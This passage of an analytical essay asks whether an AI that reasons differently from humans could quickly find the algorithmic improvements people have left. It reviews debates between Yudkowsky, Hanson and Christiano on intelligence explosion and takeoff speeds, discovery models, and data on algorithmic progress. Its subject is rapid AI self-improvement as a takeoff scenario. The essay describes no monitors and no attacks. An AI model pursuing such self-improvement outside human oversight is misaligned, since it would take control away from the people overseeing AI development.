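# Easy Gains Left in Computer Science Research and Whether an AI That Reasons Differently Could Find Them

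## The claim and where it comes from

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, exact enough for a machine to follow. Most problems can be solved by several algorithms, and some take far more work than others. Suppose a computer has to find one name in an alphabetical list of a million. The obvious procedure starts at the top and checks each name in turn, which takes about half a million checks on average. A better one checks the middle name, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the target, and repeats on what remains. Twenty halvings reduce a million names to one, so about twenty checks are enough. A computer using the first procedure would need to be some 25,000 times faster to finish as quickly as one using the second.

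Researchers call such gains algorithmic progress, meaning that a better method gets better results from the same computing hardware, or the same results from less of it. The size of a gain depends on the baseline, which is the earlier best result used for comparison. Few programmers still search a long sorted list by checking each item from the top, so using that method as the baseline would exaggerate a new method's gain. A program can also get faster while its algorithm stays the same. For instance, an optimizing compiler removes wasted steps as it translates the code people write into machine instructions.

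Some writers on the future of AI have argued that human researchers leave many cheap improvements of both kinds behind them, and that an AI whose thinking differs from ours could gather them quickly. The argument needs three premises:

1. Human research has left easy improvements in algorithms and software.
2. An AI would find different things easy from the things that people find easy.
3. It could collect those improvements fast enough to matter, for instance by speeding up AI development before people found them anyway.

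An improvement is low-hanging fruit when a given searcher could find it with little effort, so what counts as easy depends on who is looking. Computer science is a large field with good pay, and in much of it a program can act as an automatic evaluator, scoring a proposed solution without human judgement. People have therefore probably found most of the improvements that are easy for them. Each find leaves fewer behind, so the same effort yields fewer finds, which is called depletion. The claim that AI could still find many easy improvements depends mainly on the premise that it reasons differently from people, because a searcher that finds different things easy could find plenty in a field that humans have nearly depleted. Without that premise, a weaker claim remains, that AI would do what human researchers do in less time.

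### A sense for code

In *What is a codic cortex?*, a mailing-list post from May 2000, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a part of an artificial mind that would perceive program code as the visual cortex perceives a scene. When someone looks at a knife, the visual cortex picks out contrasts, then an edge, then sharpness. It does not work out what the knife is for, and thoughts about cutting come afterwards. A codic cortex would likewise pick out small features of code, then larger ones, perhaps as large as "modularity" (how cleanly a program divides into separate parts). It would not write code itself. If a line of code followed a reference to a location in memory without first checking that the reference led anywhere, the omission would stand out as an edge does to the eye. Yudkowsky suggested that one way to build such a sense was to run each line on about a hundred typical inputs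 and a thousand random ones, which would give a statistical picture of what the line was doing.

He contrasted this with a person reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The person goes line by line, works out what each line should do, and builds a logical argument that the whole program plays the game. Such arguments can be wrong, which is why programs need debugging. Unless the program is very small, the reader also loses track of how its pieces correspond and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of about the code itself. If that description is right, people would miss improvements where their summary of the program differs from the actual program. A system that could consider all the code and its larger features together, up to the limits of its working memory, would need the summary less.

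Two years later, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave an evolutionary reason to expect people to be bad at this. Our ancestors never had to program anything, so we did not evolve specialised brain machinery for it. He compares a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to paint a picture one pixel at a time. Vision feels effortless because a great deal of specialised brain tissue processes what we see before conscious thought begins, but we have no such tissue for reading code. A machine with a built-in sense for code might surpass people at programming well before it matched their general intelligence.

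The same paper lists other advantages alongside the new sense. Neurons fire at most around 200 times a second, while computer chips of the time already ran billions of sequential steps a second. Programs also do not get bored or lose their place. Optimizing compilers had already used these advantages to beat most human work on machine-level code, putting in effort that no person would, although a skilled programmer could still do better on a short, critical passage. But compilers do not change a program's design, and Yudkowsky hoped that a more capable system could apply the same effort there.

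He also described how the point at which improvements run out depends on the ability of the system looking for them. A system with a fixed set of routines applies them wherever it can, then stops. A system that searches more widely can keep finding improvements, but it needs exponentially more computing power for linear gains. A better system finds more possible improvements than it can make before its programmers improve it again. At the last stage he discussed, some of the system's improvements to itself let it find kinds of designs it could not find before. On this account, a system that has run out of improvements can find more if its abilities increase.

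Yudkowsky argued, plausibly, that evolution left people ill-equipped for code, and he guessed that engineers could build what was missing. He had no empirical evidence for this, since no codic cortex existed. His discussion also assumed that somebody had first solved the problem of general intelligence, and he insisted that a sense would be useless without a larger mind around it.

A veteran programmer, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, found the guess appealing but thought it was false. People already get better at programming, he argued, by inventing languages and ideas, and a few lines now do what once took a box of punched cards. In scientific computing, where the task stays fixed enough to compare, better algorithms had brought substantial speed-ups. He saw no reason why learning new ideas should work less well than rearranging the underlying machinery.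 His more damaging objection was that programming is "AI-complete", meaning that doing it well takes the whole of general intelligence. Computers are superb at the bookkeeping, but the hard part is designing new concepts and understanding what the program is about, and he could find no argument that the advantage in bookkeeping carries over to that.

This objection divides the remaining improvements into two kinds. A sense for code ought to expose redundant checks, wasteful copying and badly arranged data, so the codic cortex looks like a reasonable bet for finding those. The second kind includes the halving procedure. A codic sense might well detect that a loop performs half a million comparisons, but replacing the loop requires noticing that the list is in alphabetical order and seeing what that permits. The list's order is a fact about the problem as much as about the code.

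### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put the disagreement in terms that evidence could settle. He borrowed a quantity from nuclear physics called k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium gives rise to. A reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below. The first man-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. For AI, the corresponding question is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky sketched three stances, and the descriptions are his own, even for the views he rejects.

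The "intelligence fizzle" has k below one. According to this argument, steady performance gains in most interesting computing tasks require exponentially more computing power, and the easy discoveries soon run out. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of w. For a million units, the return is about 13.8 (using natural logarithms). If the AI adds that to the million and reinvests the total, the second return is only one part in a million larger than the first, so reinvestment has stalled after one round. In the accompanying scenario, engineers build an artificial John von Neumann, the mathematician Yudkowsky uses as his usual example of extreme ability. The copy does much duller work than the original because the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of copies achieve only logarithmically more than one. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who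 had defended this position seriously and at length, though he acknowledged that people who expect nothing interesting to happen may see no reason to write papers about it.

He used the term "intelligence combustion" for the case where k is slightly above one, and attributed this view to Hanson while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while many clever people reinvested what they discovered, and on this view, replacing human thinkers with machines gives no reason to expect a different curve. No single participant contributes more than a tiny share of progress in computer science, and an AI as capable as a person would be one more participant. Easy improvements may well exist, but a whole economy of people and machines finds them, and growth speeds up gradually.

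Yudkowsky's own position is the "intelligence explosion", with k well above one and a short wait between rounds. Its first assumption, that an AI could make large gains by doing "better computer science than its human inventors", is very close to the claim about leftover improvements. The AI could make these gains on computers it already had or could rent, without waiting for new chip factories. The waiting time matters because gains compound. An investment that returns 0.1 per cent an hour, with the gains reinvested for a year, would produce more than 6,000 times the starting sum, far more than one that returns a hundredfold in a year. Software changes are like the hourly investment because the wait between rounds is short. Yudkowsky accepted that they would reach a ceiling at some point, and supposed that by then the AI would be capable enough to make other kinds of improvement.

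His reasons for believing this come mostly from outside computer science. Human ancestors gained intelligence at what looks like a steady or rising rate, with no sign that each step took evolution ten times as long as the one before. Psychologists have catalogued many flaws in human thinking, and most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Human science is also inefficient because researchers spend years in school, sleep, share ideas slowly through speech, and cannot copy a skill from one head to another. These observations make it likely that minds better than ours at research are possible. They give much weaker support to the premise that today's algorithms contain many easy gains, because the remaining improvements could be hard even for a better mind.

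### Gains that come only once

A stock of overlooked improvements has an obvious weakness as the source of an intelligence explosion. Each is a one-time gain, meaning that a searcher can collect it only once and that it does not by itself make the next one easier. Once a programmer has replaced the top-to-bottom search with halving, for example, nobody can make that replacement again. Yudkowsky discusses such gains in a larger case, the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A critic can say that humans owe most of their lead to crossing two thresholds, the ability to accumulate knowledge through language and the ability to grasp abstractions such as algebra. Nobody can cross those again, so the critic would not expect better algorithms to give a machine a second leap of the same size.

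Yudkowsky took the argument about language more seriously than the one about abstraction, and worked through several replies and counter-replies to it. If speech and writing were the threshold, the printing press should have added little, but it seems to have added a great deal. He answered more generally that each gain from optimization comes only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet history has supplied a continuing stream of such gains. He could believe that humanity had crossed real thresholds, but found it much harder to believe that so young a species had crossed all of them. He also conceded that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a story about one-time gains, which leaves much of the dispute to judgement.

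The claim tends to blur two kinds of discovery, those within reach now and those that depend on earlier discoveries. Yudkowsky's remark about the chip maker Intel helps to separate them. Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, and he inferred that it expected its largest returns from discoveries that have to follow others. If all the worthwhile ideas had been one step away, in what he called a flat search space, more researchers would have found them sooner, and Intel would then have planned to cut its research budget. The easy gains left in computer science sound like the flat kind. Many copies of an AI could search for them at once and find them quickly, but the search would soon be finished. A sustained explosion needs improvements that make further ones possible, and those are harder to speed up by adding searchers.

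### Machines that learned from people

The most pointed criticism of the codic cortex came after programs that write code had become common. In 2022, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by Nate Soares and Bensinger, answered critics who asked why Yudkowsky had spent so much time on AI that improves itself. Replying in the comments, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano recalled the older argument that people program badly because they lack a codic cortex, and said that it matched the modern world poorly. AI systems were learning to write code with "similar styles and tools to humans", and no new perceptual sense had appeared.

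Christiano asked, more fundamentally, why anyone should expect AI to be unusually good at AI research relative to its other skills. A system with a special sense for code might advance quickly at programming while remaining mediocre elsewhere, but one that learned programming much as it learned everything else should reach human level there at around the same time as in other work. He expected automated research to resemble ordinary research done in a fairly "dumb" way, with many attempts and small steps, under close human oversight. Its least human feature would be large searches, and even in those each step would probably look like a human guess. He also thought that weaker systems would collect many of the available gains before any very powerful one arrived. That argument belongs with the models of how easy improvements run out.

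Christiano's observation is a strong reply to the codic cortex. Yudkowsky had imagined engineers deliberately designing a sense for code, but the systems that arrived had learned from text and programs that people wrote. Such systems would tend to inherit human habits, including habits of not looking in certain places. The observation does less to weaken the wider premise that an AI finds different things easy. Two programmers can write in the same style and still miss different things. Training can also push a system away from its human examples if the reward comes from an automatic evaluator that checks only whether the code is correct and fast. Still, with no special organ in the design to point to, the burden of proof shifts to anyone who claims a difference, who has to show it in what the systems find. Researchers have since tried to measure whether AI ideas do differ from human ones.

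### Faster, broader, different

Arguments about AI research often treat three advantages as one. An AI may be faster, making more attempts in a week than a person could in a year. It may be broader, knowing the methods of a hundred specialities where a researcher knows two or three. Or it may reason differently, and notice things a person would miss even with ample time and the right reading. The 2002 paper includes all three advantages. Rapid sequential computation gives speed, sharing memories and skills directly between minds gives breadth, and the codic sense is a difference in reasoning.

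By 2013, Yudkowsky himself had come to discount the advantage of speed. He expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, and did not think that sped-up humans would amount to superintelligence. How much speed helps depends on the field. Thinking twice as fast would help astronomers little because they would still have to wait for telescope time, but it would help pure mathematicians a lot because nearly all their work is thinking. Much of computer science is like mathematics in this respect, though anyone testing a new way of training a large AI model has to wait for the training to run.

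In the exchange with Christiano, one commenter suggested that an AI able to combine neural-network research with neuroscience, chip design and theory might produce something like a hundredfold gain in efficiency in a single paper. Christiano doubted that working across disciplines was a "silver bullet" for deep learning. He expected people to develop such combinations gradually, for modest and hard-won gains, and AI to do it slightly faster before it did it radically faster. Who is right depends on whether the missing connections between fields are easy to find for anyone who knows both fields. If they are, an AI with broad knowledge could find many of them without thinking in an unfamiliar way.

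A discovery supports the premise that an AI reasons differently only if a competent human with more time and knowledge of other fields would probably still have missed it. If more time would have been enough, the AI's advantage was speed, and if knowledge of another field would have been enough, it was breadth. The test is less clear for very large searches. A program that makes a million human-like guesses may find something no person would have found, and one could reasonably attribute that to speed or to a different way of reasoning. Speed seems the safer choice, since a patient enough team could in principle have done the same.

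The three advantages also imply different numbers of easy gains. Suppose human researchers find 100 improvements in some area easy and have already made 90 of them. An AI that is only faster has ten left to make. Now suppose another AI also finds 100 improvements easy, but only 60 of them are easy for people too. If people have made 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40, this AI has 46 left to make, more than four times as many, in a field that human experts might consider nearly finished. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the overlap between human and machine ability matters so much. A fast AI would still run out of these improvements quickly unless some of them made it better at finding more.

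## Models of how easy improvements run out

Sorting improvements into easy and hard, as in the example of the two AIs with ten and 46 improvements left to make, ignores how much effort it takes to find each one. A small probability model can include that effort. It lists the possible improvements in a field and gives each improvement i a rate hᵢ at which human effort finds it and a rate aᵢ at which an AI's effort finds it.

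Suppose people find improvement i at a constant rate of hᵢ per unit of effort. The chance that they have still missed it after T units is exp(−hᵢT). After five units, that chance is less than 1 per cent for an improvement with a rate of 1 and about 95 per cent for one with a rate of 0.01.

An AI then spends s units of effort on the same field. Its chance of finding improvement i is 1 − exp(−aᵢs), but the find is new only if people missed it. Multiplying the two chances and adding up over the whole list gives the number of new finds to expect:

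Σᵢ exp(−hᵢT) × (1 − exp(−aᵢs))

Human effort shrinks exp(−hᵢT) most for the improvements that people find easily. After people have searched a field for a long time, the sum is therefore large only if the AI has high discovery rates for improvements that people find at low rates.

### A burst and its end

In an invented example, there are 1,000 possible improvements, all equally valuable. Of these, 500 are easy for people to find (a rate of 1) and 500 are hard (a rate of 0.01). After five units of effort, people will have found about 521 on average, including almost all of the easy ones. Only about three of the remaining 479 are easy for people to find.

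An AI with the same rates as people would find about 7 new improvements in its first unit of effort. If instead a random half of each group is easy for the AI and the other half is hard, the AI is no better than people overall, since 500 of the 1,000 improvements are easy for it, the same number as for people. But people have not yet found about 239 of those 500, so the AI would find about 154 new improvements in its first unit. An AI with human rates would have to work 38 times as fast to find as many in the same time.

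The burst is short. The AI with different strengths would find about 58, 23, 10 and 5 improvements in its next four units, and only about 3 in its sixth. By then an AI with human rates would be finding slightly more, between 4 and 5 per unit, because it would have used up less of the stock.

The AI with different strengths has a larger advantage when people have already searched for longer. After five units of human effort, it finds 22 times as many improvements in its first unit as the AI with human rates. If people had put in only one unit, it would find less than twice as many, 218 compared with 121.

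The burst also shrinks as the two orders of difficulty become more alike. In the table below, the AI always finds 500 of the 1,000 improvements easy, but the number of those 500 that people also find easy varies.

| Share of the human-easy improvements that are also easy for the AI | New finds in the AI's first unit of effort | New finds in its sixth unit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 154 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 95 | 3.8 |
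| 90% | 36 | 4.3 |
| 99% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 7 | 4.5 |

Even with 90 per cent agreement, the AI at first finds about five times as many improvements as one with human rates. A modest difference could therefore still matter in a nearly depleted field, which weakens Christiano's point that AI systems learn to program much as people do. But the table assumes that the AI makes up for every human strength it lacks with a new one. If it lost a tenth of the human strengths without gaining any new ones, it would find about 7 improvements in its first unit, and there would be no burst. Evidence that AI ideas differ from human ones is therefore not enough to predict a burst, because the AI also has to be good at something that people are bad at.

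### Difficulties spread over a wide range

Improvements can take anywhere from an afternoon to decades, and often nobody can tell in advance how long one will take. In *Areas of endeavour*, an essay from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt argued that under these conditions a field tends to give logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the total effort brings the same benefit.

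For a single problem whose difficulty we don't know even roughly, Cotton-Barratt assumes that solving it will take between x and y units of work, and that each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of having solved it after z units of work is then log(z/x) / log(y/x). If a problem might take anything from one to 1,000 years of a researcher's time, the chance reaches one third after ten years and two thirds after 100, and the last third takes another 900 years.

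A whole field behaves similarly if it contains about as many problems of difficulty 10 as of difficulty 1 or 100. Solving all the problems of difficulty 10 takes ten times as much work as solving those of difficulty 1 and yields roughly the same total benefit, provided that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. The result does not depend much on the order in which researchers tackle the problems. Cotton-Barratt tried a case in which they know nothing about the problems and divide their effort equally among them. With 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, they solve 16 after 200 units of work and 58 after 1,000. At 1,000 units, the return on the next unit is about a quarter of what it was at 200, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule.

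We can add this kind of spread to the two-searcher model by keeping the 1,000 improvements and the five units of human effort but letting the rates range from 10 down to 0.001, with equal numbers of improvements at each order of magnitude. An AI with human rates then finds about 20 improvements in its first unit of effort. An AI whose order of difficulty is unrelated to the human order finds about 160 in its first unit and still finds about 10 in its sixth. The second AI therefore still has an early burst of finds without the two artificial groups, but its initial advantage is about eightfold instead of 22-fold, and its finds decline more gradually.

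Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithmic rule predicts returns that are too low at the beginning of a field and too high near the end. If an improvement's difficulty for an AI were unrelated to its difficulty for people, a field near its end for human researchers could be near its beginning for the AI, apart from the improvements people had already made. If improvements had the same order of difficulty for the AI as for people, it would start where people left off.

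The history of science offers some support for the rule. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that scientists had made first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while the resources used to make them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States followed the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt notes that other causes may also have slowed drug research. The pattern suggests that people run out of discoveries that are easy for them, but it doesn't show what a searcher with different strengths would have found.

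### A record that gets harder to beat

In these models, a field runs out of improvements because searchers keep removing them. Economists have another account, in which the supply of ideas stays the same but the standard for new ideas keeps rising. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) tried to explain why the number of researchers in industry had risen sharply over forty years while the number of patents stayed roughly flat and productivity kept growing. In his model, researchers draw techniques at random from a probability distribution, and a draw counts only if it beats the best technique found so far.

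Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, uses a simple example to show how fast improvements get harder to find. If you have recorded the temperature in Palo Alto on K days and the climate is not changing, the chance that today sets a record high is about 1 in K, because each day is equally likely to be the hottest. Similarly, after a thousand random draws, the next idea has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating the best so far, and after a million draws, about 1 in a million. This holds for practically any continuous distribution of idea quality.

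The distribution does affect how much each new record improves on the last. Kortum needed a Pareto distribution, whose thick upper tail makes extremely good draws rare but not vanishingly rare. With this distribution, each doubling of the number of draws raises the best result by the same percentage, which is about 15 per cent for a moderately thin tail (a Pareto exponent of 5). If the draws come from an exponential distribution, whose tail is thinner, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the best result, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking.

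If an AI draws ideas for an algorithm from the same distribution as people, and makes as many draws as all human researchers before it, we should expect only about 0.7 new records. An AI that reasons differently would draw from another distribution, so the one-in-K rule would not apply, but it would still have to beat the human record. A new way to search a sorted list is of little use if binary search is faster. Kortum's model is therefore stricter than the two-searcher model, which counts everything that people missed. Kortum's model seems right for a single well-defined task, where only the best method matters. The two-searcher model suits a large body of software, where a faster database and a better compiler are both worth having.

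The model also leaves out two things that matter for AI. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), assumes that researchers cannot target neglected products and that a discovery does not improve the ideas not yet found. Kortum called the first assumption strong and made the second for simplicity. An AI that could identify neglected problems would do better than the model's researchers, who search at random. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) allowed past research to improve the distribution of undiscovered ideas, but only to a limited extent, because a strong effect would have kept the number of patents per researcher from falling.

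### A better searcher and a different one

Scott Alexander's essay *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument*, whose opening the blog New Savanna (2022) reprinted, compares researchers to foragers. The foragers strip the ground around their camp first, then have to walk further each day to find food and still return by nightfall. But the first person to be seven feet tall could eat well close to the camp by picking fruit that nobody else could reach. Distance stands for how far research has to go beyond what people already know, height for intelligence, and nightfall for the end of a researcher's life.

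Alexander used the model to explain why early scientists made more and larger discoveries, made them at younger ages, and were more often amateurs. He expected these trends to be slower among the most brilliant scientists, and not to hold in fields that earlier generations could not have entered. Parts of computer science might well be such fields, since new kinds of hardware keep creating problems that programmers could not have worked on before.

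However, height ranks all the foragers on one scale, because a tall person can reach everything a short person can, and more. The model therefore allows for easy gains by an AI that is better than people at everything, but not by one that merely has different strengths. In the example with 1,000 improvements, an AI that found all of them easy would make about 303 finds in its first unit of effort, nearly twice as many as the AI with different strengths. An AI of the second kind is more like a forager of ordinary height who is good at digging up roots, and who would find plenty to eat near the camp but miss some fruit that others had seen.

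The limit on how long a researcher can work may also matter less for machines. If new copies of an AI could start with everything earlier copies had learned, they could reach improvements that take a long time to get to, without being any more capable.

In Alexander's foraging analogy, food is spread fairly evenly across the land. According to New Savanna, good ideas are spread no more evenly than diamonds. If so, one find might be worth more than hundreds of others, and counting finds would be a poor measure of progress. Cotton-Barratt explicitly excludes this case because one enormous discovery would cause a sudden jump in an otherwise smooth curve.

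### Finds that create others

Unlike foraging on ground that stays bare once stripped, research can create new opportunities, because a new idea can be an ingredient for further ideas. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, comparing research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to get better varieties. Jones explains that if a recipe can include or leave out each available ingredient, every new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes, and thirty allow more than a billion.

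Research is unlikely to run out of combinations, so Weitzman argued that growth is limited by our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones. Most combinations are useless, and an AI that could test many of them quickly with an automatic evaluator would directly ease this limit. Weitzman's model is therefore the most encouraging of these models for anyone who expects many easy gains, but the AI would succeed mainly through speed and breadth and would not need to reason differently from people.

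Jones cites patent evidence that combinations matter. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades. Jones also notes that Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas, but the yearly numbers of patents and academic publications have risen substantially. Kortum's own patent count was flat, but it left out patents that foreigners took out in the United States, and Kortum acknowledged that including them would have shown a clear rise. Patents are at best a rough guide to algorithms, because many algorithms are never patented.

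Recombination increases the number of improvements in the two-searcher model. In that example, the AI with different strengths made about 250 finds in its first five units. Suppose every two finds lead, on average, to one more improvement that the AI also finds easy. Those 250 then lead to 125 more, which lead to about 62 more, and so on, and the total approaches 500. If every ten finds led to nine more, the total would approach 2,500, and if each find led to at least one more on average, the supply would never run out. The average number of new improvements per find plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k. One-time gains don't raise this average, so a long list of them doesn't make an endless supply more likely.

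### Estimating what is left

We chose the total of 1,000 improvements in the example. In a real field nobody knows the total, but two searchers who work separately can sometimes estimate it from how much their finds overlap.

Ecologists use the method to count the fish in a lake. They catch 100, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the 80 fish in a later catch are marked, the original 100 were probably about a quarter of the population, so the lake holds about 400 fish. For improvements, let n₁ be the number people found, n₂ the number the AI found, and m the number both found. The estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

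This works only if the searches are independent, meaning that the AI is just as likely to find an improvement people have found as any other. Suppose that people and the AI search our imaginary field separately for five units of effort each, and each makes about 521 finds. If the AI's order of difficulty is unrelated to the human one, they will share about 271 finds, and the formula gives the correct total of 1,000. If each improvement is as easy for the AI as it is for people, they will share about 494, and the formula gives only 549. Together they would have found 548, so we would conclude that the field was almost finished when 452 improvements remained. If the AI's order of difficulty is the reverse of the human one, they will share only about 48, and the formula gives around 5,600.

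AI systems that learn from human work probably share some human blind spots, which would make the estimate too low. But if researchers give the AI only problems that people have failed to solve, its discoveries will hardly overlap with human ones, whatever the size of the field, and the estimate will be too high. A fair test would keep a set of recent human discoveries out of the AI's training data, let it search the whole field, and count how many of them it found unaided. Someone would still have to decide when two improvements were the same.

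### Weaker systems first

The examples so far assume that an AI with unfamiliar strengths arrives all at once in a field that only people have searched. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that this is unlikely, because a slightly worse version of something is generally easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is great at it. Companies also have strong reasons to look for easy gains. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the argument, an AI company that could make its product ten times better with a trivial change would do so. By the time a more powerful system arrived, its predecessors would already have taken the easiest improvements.

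Spreading the same burst over five generations of models shows the effect. Suppose a fifth of those 500 improvements are easy for the first generation, two fifths for the second, and so on until all are easy for the fifth. Each generation searches for one unit of effort before the next replaces it. The five generations find about 35, 45, 48, 49 and 48 improvements. If the strongest model had come first and searched alone, it would have found 154, 58, 23, 10 and 5 in successive units of effort. The totals are similar, at about 224 and 250, but gradual progress produces no burst.

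Christiano was not certain that progress would be gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, in which the world economy would double within one year before it had ever completed a doubling within four years.

Yudkowsky replied to the 2018 essay line by line, in comments that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published with a transcript of the debate that followed. He accepted that weaker systems come first, but denied that their effects must be only a little weaker. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, he argued, but those were not machines that flew 80 per cent slower. In a nuclear reaction, multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost equal, but after 10,000 rounds the first reduces the neutron count to about 0.005 per cent of its starting level, while the second multiplies it by about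 22,000. Yudkowsky added that the mediocre self-improver might come only an hour or a month before the great one, rather than years.

His comparison with neutrons concerns improvements that make further improvements possible. It applies less well to a fixed stock of overlooked gains, because crossing the threshold in a chain reaction doesn't refill the stock. For those gains, the threshold would have to be in the AI's ability to find them. Suppose the first four generations search at human rates and all 500 improvements become easy at once for the fifth. The first four then find between five and seven improvements each, and the fifth still finds about 147 in its first unit, so the burst barely shrinks.

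Something close to a burst of finds could happen if each improvement takes several steps that all have to succeed, as replacing a slow search with binary search does. A model that manages each of five steps half the time succeeds at all five about 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds 59 per cent of the time. A steady rise in skill can therefore produce a steep rise in finds. But models that managed each step 60, 70 or 80 per cent of the time would already have found many of the same improvements, so a burst would occur only if ability jumps over that range or if the intermediate models do little searching.

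The time between generations matters too. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual scenario in which early coding systems speed up AI research slightly and later ones do most of it, so each stage passes more quickly than the last. In that scenario, most of the easy gains might arrive within a few months even if Christiano is right that they are spread over several generations.

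His argument also assumes that somebody uses the weaker systems to look. Companies have good reason to search the software that earns them money, but much less reason to search an old library that volunteers maintain or an algorithm with no commercial use. A model with no new abilities could still find many improvements there, because nobody had used earlier models to look.

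## Historical data on how fast algorithms improved

The two-searcher model needs one set of discovery rates for people and another for an AI. Historical data can help us estimate only the human rates, because people made nearly all the improvements so far. The data can also show how large past gains were and whether discoveries became rarer as a field aged.

### Six domains

Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked at how existing algorithms had improved, to help estimate how quickly a machine might improve its own. She wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The domains were logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. She used competition results, rating lists and published records rather than new experiments. She concluded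 that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that accumulated fairly smoothly over the years. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats that estimate "with low confidence".

Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Elo ratings are based on players' results against each other, and a player with a 50-point advantage can expect to score about 57 per cent of the available points. Better hardware seems to have produced about half of the gain, though the estimates are very noisy. Progress was smooth from the 1960s until the last few years of the data, and virtually all of the progress after 2006 seems to have come in one jump.

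Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Engineers use SAT programs to check chip designs for errors. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, run on similar computers, between 2007 and 2011. On average, the time fell by 35 per cent in two years, or 19 per cent a year. Problems that had taken less than a second improved by 9 per cent a year, and those that had taken more than 100 seconds improved by 24 per cent. Her summary gives a range of 5 to 15 per cent a year for SAT, but her tables imply cuts in solving time of 12 to 29 per cent, depending on the type of problem.

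She also reports times collected by João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, who picked his examples afterwards to illustrate fast progress. One problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times. It is unclear what hardware was used, but two years of better chips could explain only a tiny part of the speedup. Another problem still couldn't be solved within 50 minutes in 2001. Grace preferred competitions to such collections because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows which ones will become faster to solve. Even competitions probably exaggerate general progress, since programmers work hardest on whatever somebody is measuring.

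### Algorithms in textbooks

Six domains are too few to show what is typical. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to cover the field more completely. They chose 11 areas of computer science from the syllabuses of 20 leading universities, then took one textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They supplemented these 57 textbooks with more than 1,137 research papers and sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each containing all the exact methods for one problem.

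An algorithm counted as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input. Checking a list from the top takes a number of steps proportional to its length n, while repeated halving takes a number proportional to the logarithm of n. Halving has a 25,000-fold advantage on a list of a million names, but only about a 50-fold advantage on a list of a thousand. The value of an algorithmic improvement, and how it compares with hardware improvements, therefore depends on the size of the problem.

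| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families barely improved, even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, usually because a method whose steps grew much more slowly replaced one whose steps grew exponentially. One of the faster-improving families finds which run of adjacent numbers in a list has the largest sum. In 1977 the obvious method took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Researchers cut this to n² and then to n log n within two years, and to n in 1982. For a list of a million numbers, these changes reduced the steps by a factor of about a trillion, and nobody has reduced the growth rate since.

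In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families already known, the highest share of any decade. The rate then fell. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their mathematical limit, that researchers had already found the easy improvements, or that attention had moved to approximate methods, which their data exclude. They could not tell how much each contributed to the decline.

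Their data also leave out speedups that don't change how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Removing a redundant check or rearranging data in memory, for example, can make a program several times faster. Yudkowsky's sense for code ought to find exactly these gains. The data also leave out progress on problems that are still too slow to solve at the sizes tested. A new method that takes 2ⁿ steps instead of 2²ⁿ is about a million times faster for 20 items, but both methods are useless for a thousand. A family with no recorded progress may therefore have improved a good deal in practice.

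### Old and new solvers on the same computer

Running old and new programs side by side captures both kinds of gain. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) does this for linear and integer programming. Linear programming finds the best plan when costs and limits are simple sums, such as the cheapest blend of fuels that meets a standard. In integer programming, some quantities also have to be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to buy, which makes the problems much harder.

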